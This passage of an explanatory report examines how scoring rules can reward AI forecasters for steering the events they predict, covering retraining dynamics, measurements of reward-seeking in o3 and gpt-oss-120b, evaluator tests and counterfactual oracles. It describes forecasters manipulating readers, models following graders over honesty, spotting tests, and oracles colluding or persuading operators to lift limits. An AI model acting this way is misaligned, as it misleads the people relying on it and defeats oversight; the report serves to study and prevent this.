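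In the petrol example the score-maximising forecast is wrong by 12 points and raises the probability of a shortage by 8. Here the forecast is wrong by only 5.4 points, but it raises the probability of a bank run from 10% to 94.6%. If a hundred such banks each received this forecast, about 95 would fail instead of 10, and the forecaster's average score would improve.

Other scoring rules share the Brier score's preference for extreme outcomes. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters can expect the best score only by reporting their true belief. "Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points" proves that under any such rule, each fixed point scores worse than all the higher ones or worse than all the lower ones. If the rule treats the two outcomes alike, as the Brier and logarithmic scores do, the fixed point furthest from 50% scores best.

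Other proper rules favour a particular outcome. For example, the bank's regulator could keep the Brier score and add a bonus of 1 whenever there is no run. This rule is still proper, because a forecaster without influence can't affect the bonus. The forecast with the best expected score is now about 2%, at which the true probability of a run is about 8%. That is much better for depositors, but the forecaster is still steering the outcome and understating the risk. The regulator also has to know in advance which outcome is bad, which is easy for a bank run but much harder for an election or a change in interest rates.

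### Why an honest forecast is almost never the best one

To compare scoring rules in general, let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is p, with higher scores now being better. Let g be the derivative of G, and g′ the derivative of g. For any smooth, strictly proper rule, a best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

For the Brier score, g(p)/g′(p) is p − ½, which gives the formula from the ticket market.

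An honest forecast makes the left side zero, so it can be the best forecast only if the response slope or g is also zero at that point. For the Brier score, g is zero only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a response function drawn at random from a smooth distribution that doesn't favour any exact combination of values and slopes. They prove that, with probability 1, no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is then a best forecast. They prove the same for any number of possible outcomes.

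The theorem is about whether there is an error, not its size. A forecaster that says 61.3% when the true probability is 60.1% counts as dishonest, just like one that says a bank run is certain.

Changing the scoring rule can't remove the problem entirely. For every strictly proper rule and every fixed point between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response function f for which another forecast scores better. They start with a public so credulous that f(p) = p. Every forecast is then correct, and some extreme forecast scores better than the chosen fixed point. They then weaken the public's response slightly, so that the chosen point is the only fixed point left. The extreme forecast is now slightly wrong, but it still scores better because the penalty for the error is smaller than its advantage.

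A designer could use a scoring rule that isn't strictly proper, but then, even when the forecast has no influence, the forecaster's true belief would no longer be the only report with the best expected score. Neither kind of rule can therefore guarantee exact honesty both with and without influence.

### How wrong the forecast can be

The same formula limits the size of the error. If the response function is nowhere steeper than L, then the score-maximising forecast satisfies

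|p − f(p)| ≤ L × max |g/g′|.

The maximum of |g/g′| is ½ for the Brier score and about 0.22 for the logarithmic score. When L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, the honest forecast, and dividing the bound on the error by 1 − L gives an upper limit on the forecast's distance from it. For a slope of 0.4, the error is at most 20 percentage points under the Brier score and about 9 under the logarithmic score. The distance from the honest forecast is at most 33 points under the Brier score and about 15 under the logarithmic score.

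The logarithmic score does better because its penalty for false certainty is unlimited. In the petrol example, the score-maximising forecast is 73% and the true probability is 65%, an error of 8 points instead of 12. But the score doesn't protect the bank. The score-maximising forecast there is about 97%, which makes the probability of a run about 94%.

Evaluators can use the bound without knowing the whole response function, as long as they can put an upper limit on its slope. The bound gives no reassurance when a forecast strongly influences the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that as the slope approaches 1, the score-maximising forecast can be almost 100 points from the only honest one under any strictly proper rule, even if the score-maximising forecast is almost correct once published.

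### Scoring rules that force near-honesty

For events with two outcomes, designers can make the error as small as they like by choosing a rule with a small g/g′. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule, g(p) = e^(Kp), so g/g′ = 1/K and the error is at most L/K. With a slope of 0.4 and K = 40, the error can't exceed one percentage point. In the petrol example, the best forecast under this rule is 61.7%, and the true probability is 60.7%.

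The drawback of that precision is that the stakes vary enormously between questions. Under the rule with K = 40, the penalty for a misstatement of any given size is e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as large when the true probability is 75% as when it is 25%. If a five-point misstatement costs the forecaster one cent on the less likely event, the same misstatement costs it $4.85 million on the more likely one.

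Nobody could pay a human forecaster on such a scale. An AI system trained with the rule might learn to forecast likely events well and unlikely ones badly, because errors on unlikely events would hardly affect its total score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no rule guaranteeing a small error can avoid this wide range of stakes, because the ratio between the highest and lowest stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

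A scoring rule that keeps forecasts nearly honest can still influence which fixed point the forecaster chooses. The exponential rule favours the highest one, so a forecaster predicting the bank run would say about 91%, and a run would be about that likely. Reversing the rule to favour low probabilities would lead to a forecast just under 10%. As with the bonus, the designer has to decide which outcome to favour.

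### Three or more outcomes

The exponential rule works because a forecast about a single event can only move up or down a line, and the designer can make the score rise steeply along that line. But with three outcomes, the possible forecasts fill a triangle, and the expected score of an honest forecast stays the same along certain curves across it.

Oesterheld and colleagues use this to construct a public whose response rewards misreporting. When the forecaster moves its report along one of these curves, the true probabilities shift towards a region where scores are higher. The misreport itself lowers the forecaster's score only slightly, and the shift raises it. They conclude that for any given amount of influence, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every possible response.

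The theorem still applies if a three-way question is split into three yes-or-no questions and their scores are added. If the three probabilities have to sum to 100%, the total is itself a proper scoring rule for three outcomes.

The theorem establishes only a tiny minimum error, which limits the damage it does. For small slopes, the proven minimum is about 0.013 times the slope, or roughly a tenth of a percentage point at a slope of 0.1. The smallest error a designer could achieve may be larger, but the proof doesn't establish that.

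### A simulation of random worlds

To see how large the errors might typically be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated a forecaster that used the Brier score in 1,000 imaginary worlds, each with five possible outcomes. For each outcome, they randomly drew the true probabilities that would result if the forecaster declared that outcome certain. A less extreme forecast produced a weighted average of those probabilities. They stopped 52 calculations that ran for more than two minutes, which left 948 worlds.

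The average distance between the published forecast and the true probabilities was 0.100. Distance here means the square root of the summed squared gaps, so moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another gives a distance of 0.100. The middle half of the worlds had distances between 0.042 and 0.138. The average distance from the honest forecast was 0.152, equivalent to moving about 11 points.

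The forecast's error was more strongly correlated with how far the honest forecast was from giving all five outcomes equal chances (0.41) than with how steeply the outcome responded to the forecast (0.31). Measuring only the steepness of that response would therefore give a poor idea of how wrong the forecast was likely to be.

The simulation mainly shows that large errors don't require a specially constructed example. Its averages aren't estimates for real forecasts, because it drew the public's response to forecasts at random, assumed that response was linear and gave the forecaster exact knowledge of it. Drawing the simulated worlds differently would have changed the averages, and giving forecasts less influence would have made them smaller.

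### Fining the forecaster for misstatements

Another approach keeps the score and punishes dishonesty separately. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies a forecaster that faces audits, for example by investigators who subpoena a financial institution's documents to find out whether it misreported an economic figure. In the simplest version, the expected fine grows with the square of the gap between the published probability and the honest one.

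If the petrol forecaster's expected fine equals that squared gap, its best forecast falls from 80% to 63.3%. A fine ten times as large lowers it to 60.4%. The best forecast never reaches 60%, however large the fine, and Chan proves a similar result for every strictly proper rule. Overstating the risk by one point improves the forecaster's expected accuracy score by about 0.0008 and adds 0.0001 to the smaller fine. Halving the overstatement roughly halves the gain but divides the fine by four, so the gain always exceeds the fine when the overstatement is small enough.

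This result depends on assuming that the expected fine barely rises when the forecaster misstates their belief slightly. A fine proportional to the gap between the stated forecast and the forecaster's belief would make 60% the best petrol forecast, provided the rate was above 0.08 per unit, but auditors would then have to be much better at catching small misstatements. Chan's formula is still encouraging in one way, because a large enough fine makes the remaining error negligible, and it hardly matters whether the forecaster says 60% or 60.4%.

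The greater difficulty is carrying out the audit. Investigators need an independent idea of the honest probability, and Chan points out that a false forecast may look as plausible as the true one. They must also decide what counts as honest. In one of Chan's models, extreme forecasts push the event's probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win don't bother to vote. Chan treats the probability before publication as the honest answer. But if that probability is 90%, publishing it lowers the true probability to about 64%, so a forecaster can pass the audit with a number that is badly wrong by the time readers use it.

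Chan also proposes paying a flat fee and relying on fines alone. The forecaster then has no score to improve by steering, so it minimises its expected fine by being honest. For a human expert, this resembles a salary with the threat of dismissal for lying. Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A flat fee also gives a forecaster no incentive to become better informed.

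### Scoring the error alone

Since the incentive to steer comes from the unpredictability term, an obvious remedy is to remove it. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the error, (p − f(p))². The person paying the forecaster doesn't know f(p), but can estimate the error from several comparable cases in which the same forecast was published. If the event happened in a share s of n cases, the estimate is

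(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The subtraction removes the part of the gap expected from chance. Suppose ten regions receive a forecast of 80% and seven have shortages. The estimate is then 0.01 − 0.21/9, or about −0.013. A single estimate can be negative, but over many repetitions of the petrol example the average would be 0.0144 for a forecast of 80% and zero for an honest 60%. Boeken and colleagues prove that a forecaster paid according to such estimates does best by being correct after publication, whenever a correct forecast exists.

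The method needs at least two comparable cases, so it can't score a forecast about whether one particular bank will fail next week. If there are several fixed points, they all have zero error, so the forecaster could predict either a 10% or a 90% chance of a bank run and get the same score. Heitzig warns that a system could learn to influence outcomes through whatever rule it uses to make such a choice.

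Removing the unpredictability term also removes a reward for knowledge. The weatherman who said 70% every morning and his better-informed colleague would both have zero error, so they would receive the same score. The colleague's better Brier score came entirely from the unpredictability term. A reader commenting on "Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points" asked where a forecaster's skill would come from if the score no longer favoured confident answers.

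A forecaster can therefore lower the unpredictability term either by learning more about the world or by making the world easier to predict, and the Brier score rewards both equally.

### What the theorems assume about the forecaster

These results describe which forecast earns the best score, but they don't show that any real AI system looks for it. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, the forecaster knows how the public will respond and uses that knowledge to choose the forecast with the highest expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues also discuss training methods that settle on fixed points instead, because these methods adjust the forecast to the outcomes without counting the forecast's effect on those outcomes.

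Even a system that did pursue its score might find it hard to discover by trial and error that steering helps. In the petrol example, steering lowers the average loss by 0.008 per forecast, but individual losses vary far more. A system would need about 5,500 forecasts at 60% and another 5,500 at 80% before the expected difference was twice its standard error. A system that could reason about its readers might work out the advantage without any trials.

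An improving score isn't evidence of such reasoning either. The supposed AI in Naito and Shirado's experiment became more accurate without ever changing its predictions, and an observer who saw only the rising accuracy could easily have thought it was learning.

Developers train AI forecasters on the Brier score. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published in March 2026, describes how the forecasting company Mantic used it as the reward when training gpt-oss-120b, an openly available language model. Mantic chose the Brier score over the logarithmic score because it made training more stable. The company trained the model on about 10,000 questions about events between August 2024 and December 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff. The developers already knew the answers to these questions, so the model's forecasts could not affect the outcomes.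 The response function was therefore flat for each question, and the honest forecast scored best.

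## Judging whether a particular AI system would steer

A forecaster may not learn to steer even if its score rewards steering. Whether a particular system would steer depends on how its developers trained it and chose between versions of it, and on how it behaves in situations its training did not cover.

### Retraining treats the outcome as given

Developers often respond to changing data by retraining the model on recent outcomes and publishing new forecasts. Suppose the petrol system from the earlier sections, with f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p, starts by publishing 20% everywhere. Shortages follow in 44% of regions, so the retrained model publishes 44%. Later versions publish 53.6%, 57.4% and 59.0%, approaching the fixed point at 60%.

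The score-maximising forecast is 80%, but retraining doesn't lead there. The derivative of the expected Brier loss shows why:

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The term 2(p − f(p)) is what the forecaster gains or loses by changing its forecast while the outcome stays the same. The term f′(p)(1 − 2p) comes from the forecast's effect on the outcome. Retraining uses only the first term, because the outcomes are already in the data by the time the model changes. At 60% the first term is zero, so retraining stops. The second term is −0.08 there, so a training method that included it would keep raising the forecast until it reached 80%.

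Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), whose paper brought performative prediction into machine learning, named the two end points. A predictor is performatively stable if no other predictor would do better on the outcomes that the first one produces. It is performatively optimal if no other predictor would do better when each is judged on the outcomes it would itself produce. Their example is a biased coin with a feature X that is either 1 or −1. The predictor gives heads a probability of ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. The stable choice of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal choice is μ/(1 − 2ε). Setting μ = 0.06, ε = 0.4 and X = 1 reproduces the petrol forecast, with a stable prediction of 60% and an optimal one of 80%.

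Developers can check stability with data they already have, by refitting the model to current outcomes and seeing whether it changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there don't contradict the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that finding an optimal predictor usually requires knowing how outcomes would respond to forecasts nobody has published. A system that is only refitted to recent data lacks this information, which is some reassurance about ordinary retraining.

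### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the distribution of outcomes can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The loss must have an upward curvature of at least γ everywhere, and β limits how quickly its gradient changes as the data or the parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For one probability under the Brier score, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that the response slope stays between −1 and 1. In the petrol example the slope is 0.4, so each round shrinks the remaining gap by 60%.

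Retraining can fail to converge if ε is too large or the loss lacks either property. The epidemic example, with its threshold at 50%, is a simple case. A forecast of 0% leads to an outbreak, so the retrained model forecasts 100%. That prevents the next outbreak, so the model returns to 0%, and the cycle repeats forever. The forecast with the best score is 50%, at which an outbreak is certain.

The theorem also doesn't cover most neural networks, whose loss doesn't curve upward everywhere as their parameters change. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats outcomes as depending on the network's predictions instead of directly on its parameters. It again uses repeated retraining to look for a stable point.

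Even if an evaluator rules out steering, a model can still cause harm, because retraining can converge on a harmful forecast. The bank in the earlier sections has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. If the first version of a model forecasts 55%, retraining lowers the forecast to 10%. If the first version forecasts 65%, retraining raises it to 90%, and the bank probably fails. Neither model steers, because neither chooses its forecast for its effect, but what happens to the bank still depends on the starting forecast.

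### How steering could arise anyway

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways a system might come to steer even if its developers never meant to train it on the effects of its forecasts: search over possible forecasts, selection pressures other than gradient descent, generalisation from historical data, and training methods that don't use gradients.

Search means comparing several possible forecasts and publishing the one with the best expected score. Developers might build this in, or a model might learn to do it in training. A language model that reasons in writing before it answers could make the comparison in that text, where an evaluator might be able to read it.

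Hudson's route through non-gradient training is something of a catch-all for future methods. For example, an evolutionary method might try many variants of a forecaster and keep those with the best results. If those results came from published forecasts, they would include any effect the forecasts had on the outcomes.

Gradient-based training can have the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose developers published every trial forecast about petrol and scored it against what happened next. Forecasts of 80% would score slightly better on average than forecasts of 60%, so training would favour 80% even if the developers had never considered motorists and the model had no representation of them. The problem depends on whether the outcome used for scoring came after people had read the forecast.

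### An early experiment on selection

The evidence on selection comes from small systems. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that could improve their performance by changing the data they would later receive. They call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "hidden" if it is present but not revealed. A learner might fail to pursue even a revealed incentive, perhaps because the task is too hard, so the researchers made their tests extremely simple.

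In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best honest prediction for both is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. The false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later. In the other test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point in the current round but gains it a full point in the next. The researchers set the learner to count only its current reward, so it passes the test by defecting.

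Learners using ordinary gradient-based training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed the tests, even though the loss and rewards were the same. A learner that happened to make its own future easier was doing well at the time of copying, so its parameters spread. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between copying.

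Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, failed as population-based training did. It was also supposed to ignore future rewards, but it cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current move tended to match its previous one, so cooperation kept occurring in rounds with high rewards, and Q-learning overestimated its value.

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that another learner benefits from what it did. In both tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen with ordinary training, though small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

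It did not work well in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender, where each article shown could change a user's interests or drive the user away. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users more, and eventually almost everyone remaining on the service was of one type. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The researchers had built the users' reactions into the simulation, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large such effects are on real news sites. It shows that changing the training method can increase these effects while the performance measure stays the same.

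Context swapping wouldn't help with the petrol forecast in any case, because it separates a learner from the later benefits of its behaviour, and the petrol forecaster gains on the same forecast it published.

Selection can also happen in commercial forecasting, when a company gives two versions of a model to different customers and keeps the one with the better live score. If one version forecasts 60% in its regions and the other forecasts 80% in similar regions, the second will eventually score better and be kept. This would take a long time if the difference were as small as in the petrol example, but less time if readers responded more strongly to the forecasts.

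### Good training scores fit more than one kind of forecaster

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), an inventor trains a general prediction machine only to reduce its prediction error, and other characters explain why it might still produce self-fulfilling prophecies. One argument compares the inside of the machine to a prediction market, in which the parts that predict well gain influence over the output. A trader can profit by betting on an unlikely event and then causing it, and a part of the machine might gain influence in a similar way, even if the machine as a whole had no plan. The story is a thought experiment and offers no evidence about real networks. A part could gain influence this way only if training used outcomes that the machine's own forecasts had affected.

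Rubi and Johannes's argument in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* doesn't need this condition. They consider an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, trained on historical data. It could be consequence-aware, meaning that it takes the effects of its forecast into account when choosing it, or consequence-blind, meaning that it doesn't. Forecasts on historical questions have no effects, so both kinds of oracle give the same answers and get the same score. Even a high score therefore can't show which kind the developers have built.

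The training data also leave open whether an oracle would try only to make each forecast as accurate as possible or would try to maximise its accuracy over all the questions it will ever face. An oracle of the second kind could gain by moving the world towards a state in which people ask easier questions. An oracle might also try to make an old forecast come true if it later got the chance. Rubi and Johannes think training is more likely than not to produce an oracle that considers each forecast separately, but they know of no way to guarantee or test this. Such an oracle could still gain by influencing the event it was forecasting.

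Training might produce a system that forecasts honestly, because honesty is the simpler procedure. Any good forecaster has to estimate the probability of the event. Reporting that estimate takes fewer steps than also calculating which report would score best, and on historical questions the extra calculation never improves the score.

This argument is fairly persuasive for a system that has only learned to forecast. It is weaker for a general language model that has learned from other tasks to work out how its answers will be graded. Such a model can already do the extra calculation, so leaving it out may no longer be the simpler option.

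A consequence-blind oracle with an accurate picture of the world may still know that people read forecasts from a system like itself, without connecting that system to its own choice of forecast. To predict what people will do, it then has to predict what that system will say. If it follows this reasoning through, it may end at a fixed point, and it is unclear which one.

### Models trained only on resolved questions

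Developers of current forecasters have a good reply to many of these worries. If a model learns only from questions that had already resolved, as Mantic's version of gpt-oss-120b did, its training has never rewarded it for influencing an outcome. This is true even with reinforcement learning, because nobody who could change the answer reads the forecasts the model makes during training.

The reply still holds if the company retrains the model after release. Suppose the petrol company adds last month's shortages to its training questions. Those shortages partly reflect the forecasts it published last month, but the new model's trial forecasts can't change them. This is again the retraining process of Perdomo and colleagues, which leads to a fixed point where it converges. A company can therefore train on outcomes that its earlier forecasts influenced without rewarding steering, provided it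 scores new forecasts on questions whose outcomes are already settled.

The protection disappears if the company uses the scores of its published forecasts as a reward or to choose between versions. This could happen without anyone regarding it as training. For example, a manager who releases the version with the best live Brier score is rewarding influence over outcomes as well as forecasting skill.

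The reply also doesn't establish what a model will do in a situation it never met in training. Training on resolved questions doesn't reward a model for steering, but it can't teach the model not to steer either, because steering is never possible on those questions. A model could still come to steer through generalisation, as Hudson describes. How likely that is may depend on what the model learned elsewhere, since a model such as gpt-oss-120b has had a good deal of other training before it is trained to forecast.

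### Models that follow the grader

When a scoring rule creates an incentive to steer, reward-seeking is the disposition most likely to make a system act on it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever process scores the model's answers. A reward-seeking forecaster that expected to be scored with the Brier score, and understood how motorists would react, would have a reason to publish 80%.

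Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves exactly like an honest one whenever the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues address this by changing what the model believes. They train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task while the company's leadership wants honesty; in the other, these preferences are reversed. They then give both copies the same task and measure how differently they behave.

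They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. In one task, the model had to either keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to finish the job. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded task completion, and 24% of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

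Across 14 coding evaluations, the late versions also followed the grader more than the early ones did. When the documents contrasted two authorities other than the grader, the effect stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to documents in general.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results may not hold for the model that OpenAI released. The tendency also varies between models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

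The results for gpt-oss-120b are more relevant to forecasting because Mantic trained its forecaster from this model. The ordinary model's behaviour moved towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 for a copy trained to cheat on tests for a higher reward. Mantic's training could have raised or lowered this tendency, and someone would have to test the finished forecaster to find out.

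*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to support the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards can help in every kind of task, while a more specialized habit helps only in one. If this is right, a forecaster built on a general model with very varied training deserves more suspicion than one trained on forecasting alone. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more or less common. Researchers could treat steering as the trait and track it from one version of a system to the next.

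None of this work shows a deployed forecaster steering. Krueger and colleagues' recommender was a simulation, and Højmark and colleagues' results concern coding and honesty. Both studies make it plausible that a capable model would steer if it had readers and expected to be scored, but how plausible depends on the model. The best way to find out whether a particular model would steer is to test it.

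### Tests an evaluator could run

The easiest check is to ask the developers whether they have ever used scores from published forecasts to reward the model in training or to choose which version to keep. If they have, the evaluator should assume there was some pressure to steer, and ask how much those forecasts could have influenced the outcomes they predicted.

Next, the evaluator can give the model a case in which the honest answer and the steering answer are far apart. For example, the evaluator might tell the model that a region has a 45% chance of a petrol shortage if nobody sees a forecast, and that the chance is f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p if a forecast of p is published. The evaluator then changes the scoring rule by adding 1 to the score, either when there is no shortage or when there is one. Both rules are still proper, so an honest forecaster has no reason to change its answer.

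| What the model is told | Forecasts as if nobody will read it | Aims to be correct once published | Maximises its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast stays sealed, Brier score | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Forecast is published, Brier score | 45% | 60% | 80% |
| Published, with a bonus if there is no shortage | 45% | 60% | 0% |
| Published, with a bonus if there is a shortage | 45% | 60% | 100% |

A change from 45% to 60% on publication is not evidence of steering, since 60% is the only forecast that will be correct once motorists have read it. The bonuses are more revealing because they move a score-maximising forecast from 0% to 100% and leave the other two unchanged. The evaluator can judge this from the forecasts alone, without waiting for any shortages. A few hundred variations on the question, with different events and response functions, would be more informative than years of live scores.

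A model that answers 60% throughout may still not be honest. It may be unable to work out which forecast would score best, which the evaluator can check by asking it openly. Or it may have recognised the test. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that identified a stated grader preference as a trap and chose the other side, in one case because the model judged that graders would reward this. Reading the model's written reasoning helps, but can miss cases. On tasks designed to bring out reasoning about the grader, the two o3 versions reasoned about it in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%.

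Højmark and colleagues' own method teaches the forecaster the scoring rule through training instead of stating it in the question. The evaluator would train one copy of the forecaster on documents in which its grader adds a bonus when the predicted event happens, and another on documents in which the grader adds the bonus when the event doesn't happen. Both copies would then forecast events that readers can influence, such as petrol shortages, and events that they can't, such as rain. If the copies' forecasts differ for shortages but not for rain, that is strong evidence of steering. If they differ equally for both, the documents have probably just made one copy more inclined to predict that events will happen. The comparison with rain is needed because such documents can have side effects. In the promise experiment, both sets of documents made the early version of o3 more honest, probably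 because they mentioned honesty so often.

A more expensive test, following Krueger and colleagues, puts the forecaster in a simulated country where published forecasts change what happens. The evaluator trains one copy only on events it can't influence, then stops training and switches the influence on. If that copy's forecasts move past the fixed points towards the forecasts that maximise its score, the model has generalised from honest forecasting to steering. Another copy trains with the influence switched on from the start. If only this copy learns to steer, the danger comes from training on scores for events it can influence, and developers can avoid it by not using those scores to train the model or to choose between versions. They would have to repeat the tests for each new version, since o3's behaviour changed a great deal within a single training run.

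## Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Besides testing each version of a forecaster for steering, developers can score it in a way that doesn't reward steering. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed doing this with a counterfactual oracle, which is scored only when nobody reads its answer.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose the petrol company adopts the scheme. An operator asks how likely a shortage is in a particular region next week. The system produces a probability, and a computer stores it before anyone can see it. With a small probability, say 1%, the computer then hides the forecast from everyone, an event Armstrong and O'Rorke call an erasure. The region gets no forecast for that week, and when the week is over a simple program scores the hidden forecast against what happened. In the other 99% of cases, the company publishes the forecast and the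 system receives a fixed reward, whatever it forecast and whatever happens.

The reward is therefore

R = E × S(p, y) + (1 − E) × c,

where E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 if not, S(p, y) is the score for forecasting p when the outcome is y, and c is the constant. Let ε be the probability of an erasure and q₀ the probability of a shortage when nobody sees the forecast. If S is the Brier score with a minus sign, so that higher is better, the expected reward is

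−ε[(p − q₀)² + q₀(1 − q₀)] + (1 − ε)c.

The response function f(p) does not appear in the expression. A published forecast can still cause shortages, but the system earns c in those regions whether or not a shortage occurs. In a region with an erasure, motorists never see the forecast, so q₀ is the same for every p. The only term that depends on the forecast is (p − q₀)², which is smallest when p = q₀. McCarthy's condition, that the forecaster cannot influence the event, holds again whenever a forecast is scored.

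In the previous section's test question, a region had a 45% chance of a shortage if nobody saw a forecast, and a chance of f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p if people saw a forecast of p. Under the ordinary Brier score, the best forecast was 80%. On an erased question, the chance stays at 45%, so forecasting 80% has an expected loss of 0.370, compared with 0.2475 for forecasting 45%. Steering improved the ordinary score by 0.008 per forecast, but when only erased questions are scored, it worsens the score by about 0.12 per scored forecast.

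*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) reaches the same conclusion using diagrams whose arrows show what affects what. The answer affects the world only when people read it, and the world affects the reward only when nobody does, so the system never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the scheme as two parallel worlds, one with readers and one without, where only the world without readers affects the reward.

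Scoring only unread answers works only if the system can't affect the random draw that decides which answers people read. In Everitt and colleagues' version, an unread answer scores 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, while a read answer scores 0. A system that could influence the draw would therefore gain by keeping its surest answers unread and having people read its doubtful ones. Making the draw after the computer has stored the answer, with a random number generator the system can't reach, prevents the obvious ways of influencing it.

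### Choosing from a short list

The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to manipulate its readers, but a long answer could still accidentally mislead them or persuade them to lift restrictions on the system. Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, guards against this by letting the system choose only from a short list of answers that the operators have written. This works as long as none of the listed answers could do serious harm.

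This design doesn't prevent steering, because it scores answers that people have read. A petrol forecaster limited to 0%, 10%, 20% and so on would still get its best expected score by answering 80%. The two designs work well together, though, since a probability is already a very short message and erasure removes the reward for choosing a false one.

Operators can safely split a large question between oracles only if they can verify the parts of the answer one at a time. If two oracles each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer, each chooses from only 32 possible messages instead of 1,024. But if the operators can't check the first half until they have the second, the two oracles could jointly compose a harmful message that neither could send alone.

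### The same idea without a reward

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether the scheme needed a reward at all. Armstrong (2019) showed in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that it doesn't. A sequence predictor is a model that reads a history of observations and predicts the next one. Armstrong adds a marker to the history each time an erasure occurs. To get a forecast, the operators always insert the marker and have the model predict what follows it, although they will probably publish the answer. The scheme requires that, once the marker is in the history, the model's prediction doesn't affect the probability of any observation.

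Armstrong points out that such an answer is easy to interpret, because it estimates what would have happened if nobody had seen it. A forecast that must be right after publication is harder to interpret unless the reader knows where the fixed points are. The bank in the earlier sections has three fixed points and the epidemic has none, but each has exactly one probability for the case without a forecast. Operators can also run the model with and without the marker and compare the answers. If the petrol model gives 45% with it and 60% without it, the 15-point difference is the model's own estimate of its influence.

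Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the scheme in standard machine-learning terms. The developers train the model on examples with known outcomes, keep training it while it is in use, and choose the training examples at random from the questions people ask. An erasure means that a question has become a training example. The outcome must come from a process that the model's answer can't affect, but anyone may see the question.

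Training only on resolved questions can't teach a model not to steer outcomes. Erasure instead uses live questions whose forecasts people would normally have read. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* argues that if developers choose the training examples after the model has answered, and the model can't predict their choice, the answers they score can't differ noticeably from the answers people use. A model that forecasts well when it is scored must therefore also forecast well when people use its answers.

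That guarantee is about averages. If a model gives a disastrous answer to one question in ten thousand and the erasure rate is 1%, people will read an average of 99 such answers before the operators score one.

### The price of hidden answers

The main cost is that learning is slow. To check whether events given a probability of about 50% really happen half the time, to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the company needs

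1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

scored answers. At an erasure rate of 1%, that takes about 38,400 questions. A company forecasting for 200 regions a week would need nearly four years. Raising the rate to 10% cuts this to about 19 weeks, but one region in ten then goes without a forecast. These figures also assume that the outcomes are independent, whereas a strike at one refinery could cause shortages in dozens of regions in the same week.

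Detecting a large departure from honesty takes much less data. If the system forecasts 80% where 45% would be right, the expected difference in loss reaches twice its standard error after about 32 erasures. At an erasure rate of 1%, that takes about 3,200 questions, or 16 weeks. Developers can reduce the number of erasures needed by training the model on resolved questions first and using the erasures only to correct it.

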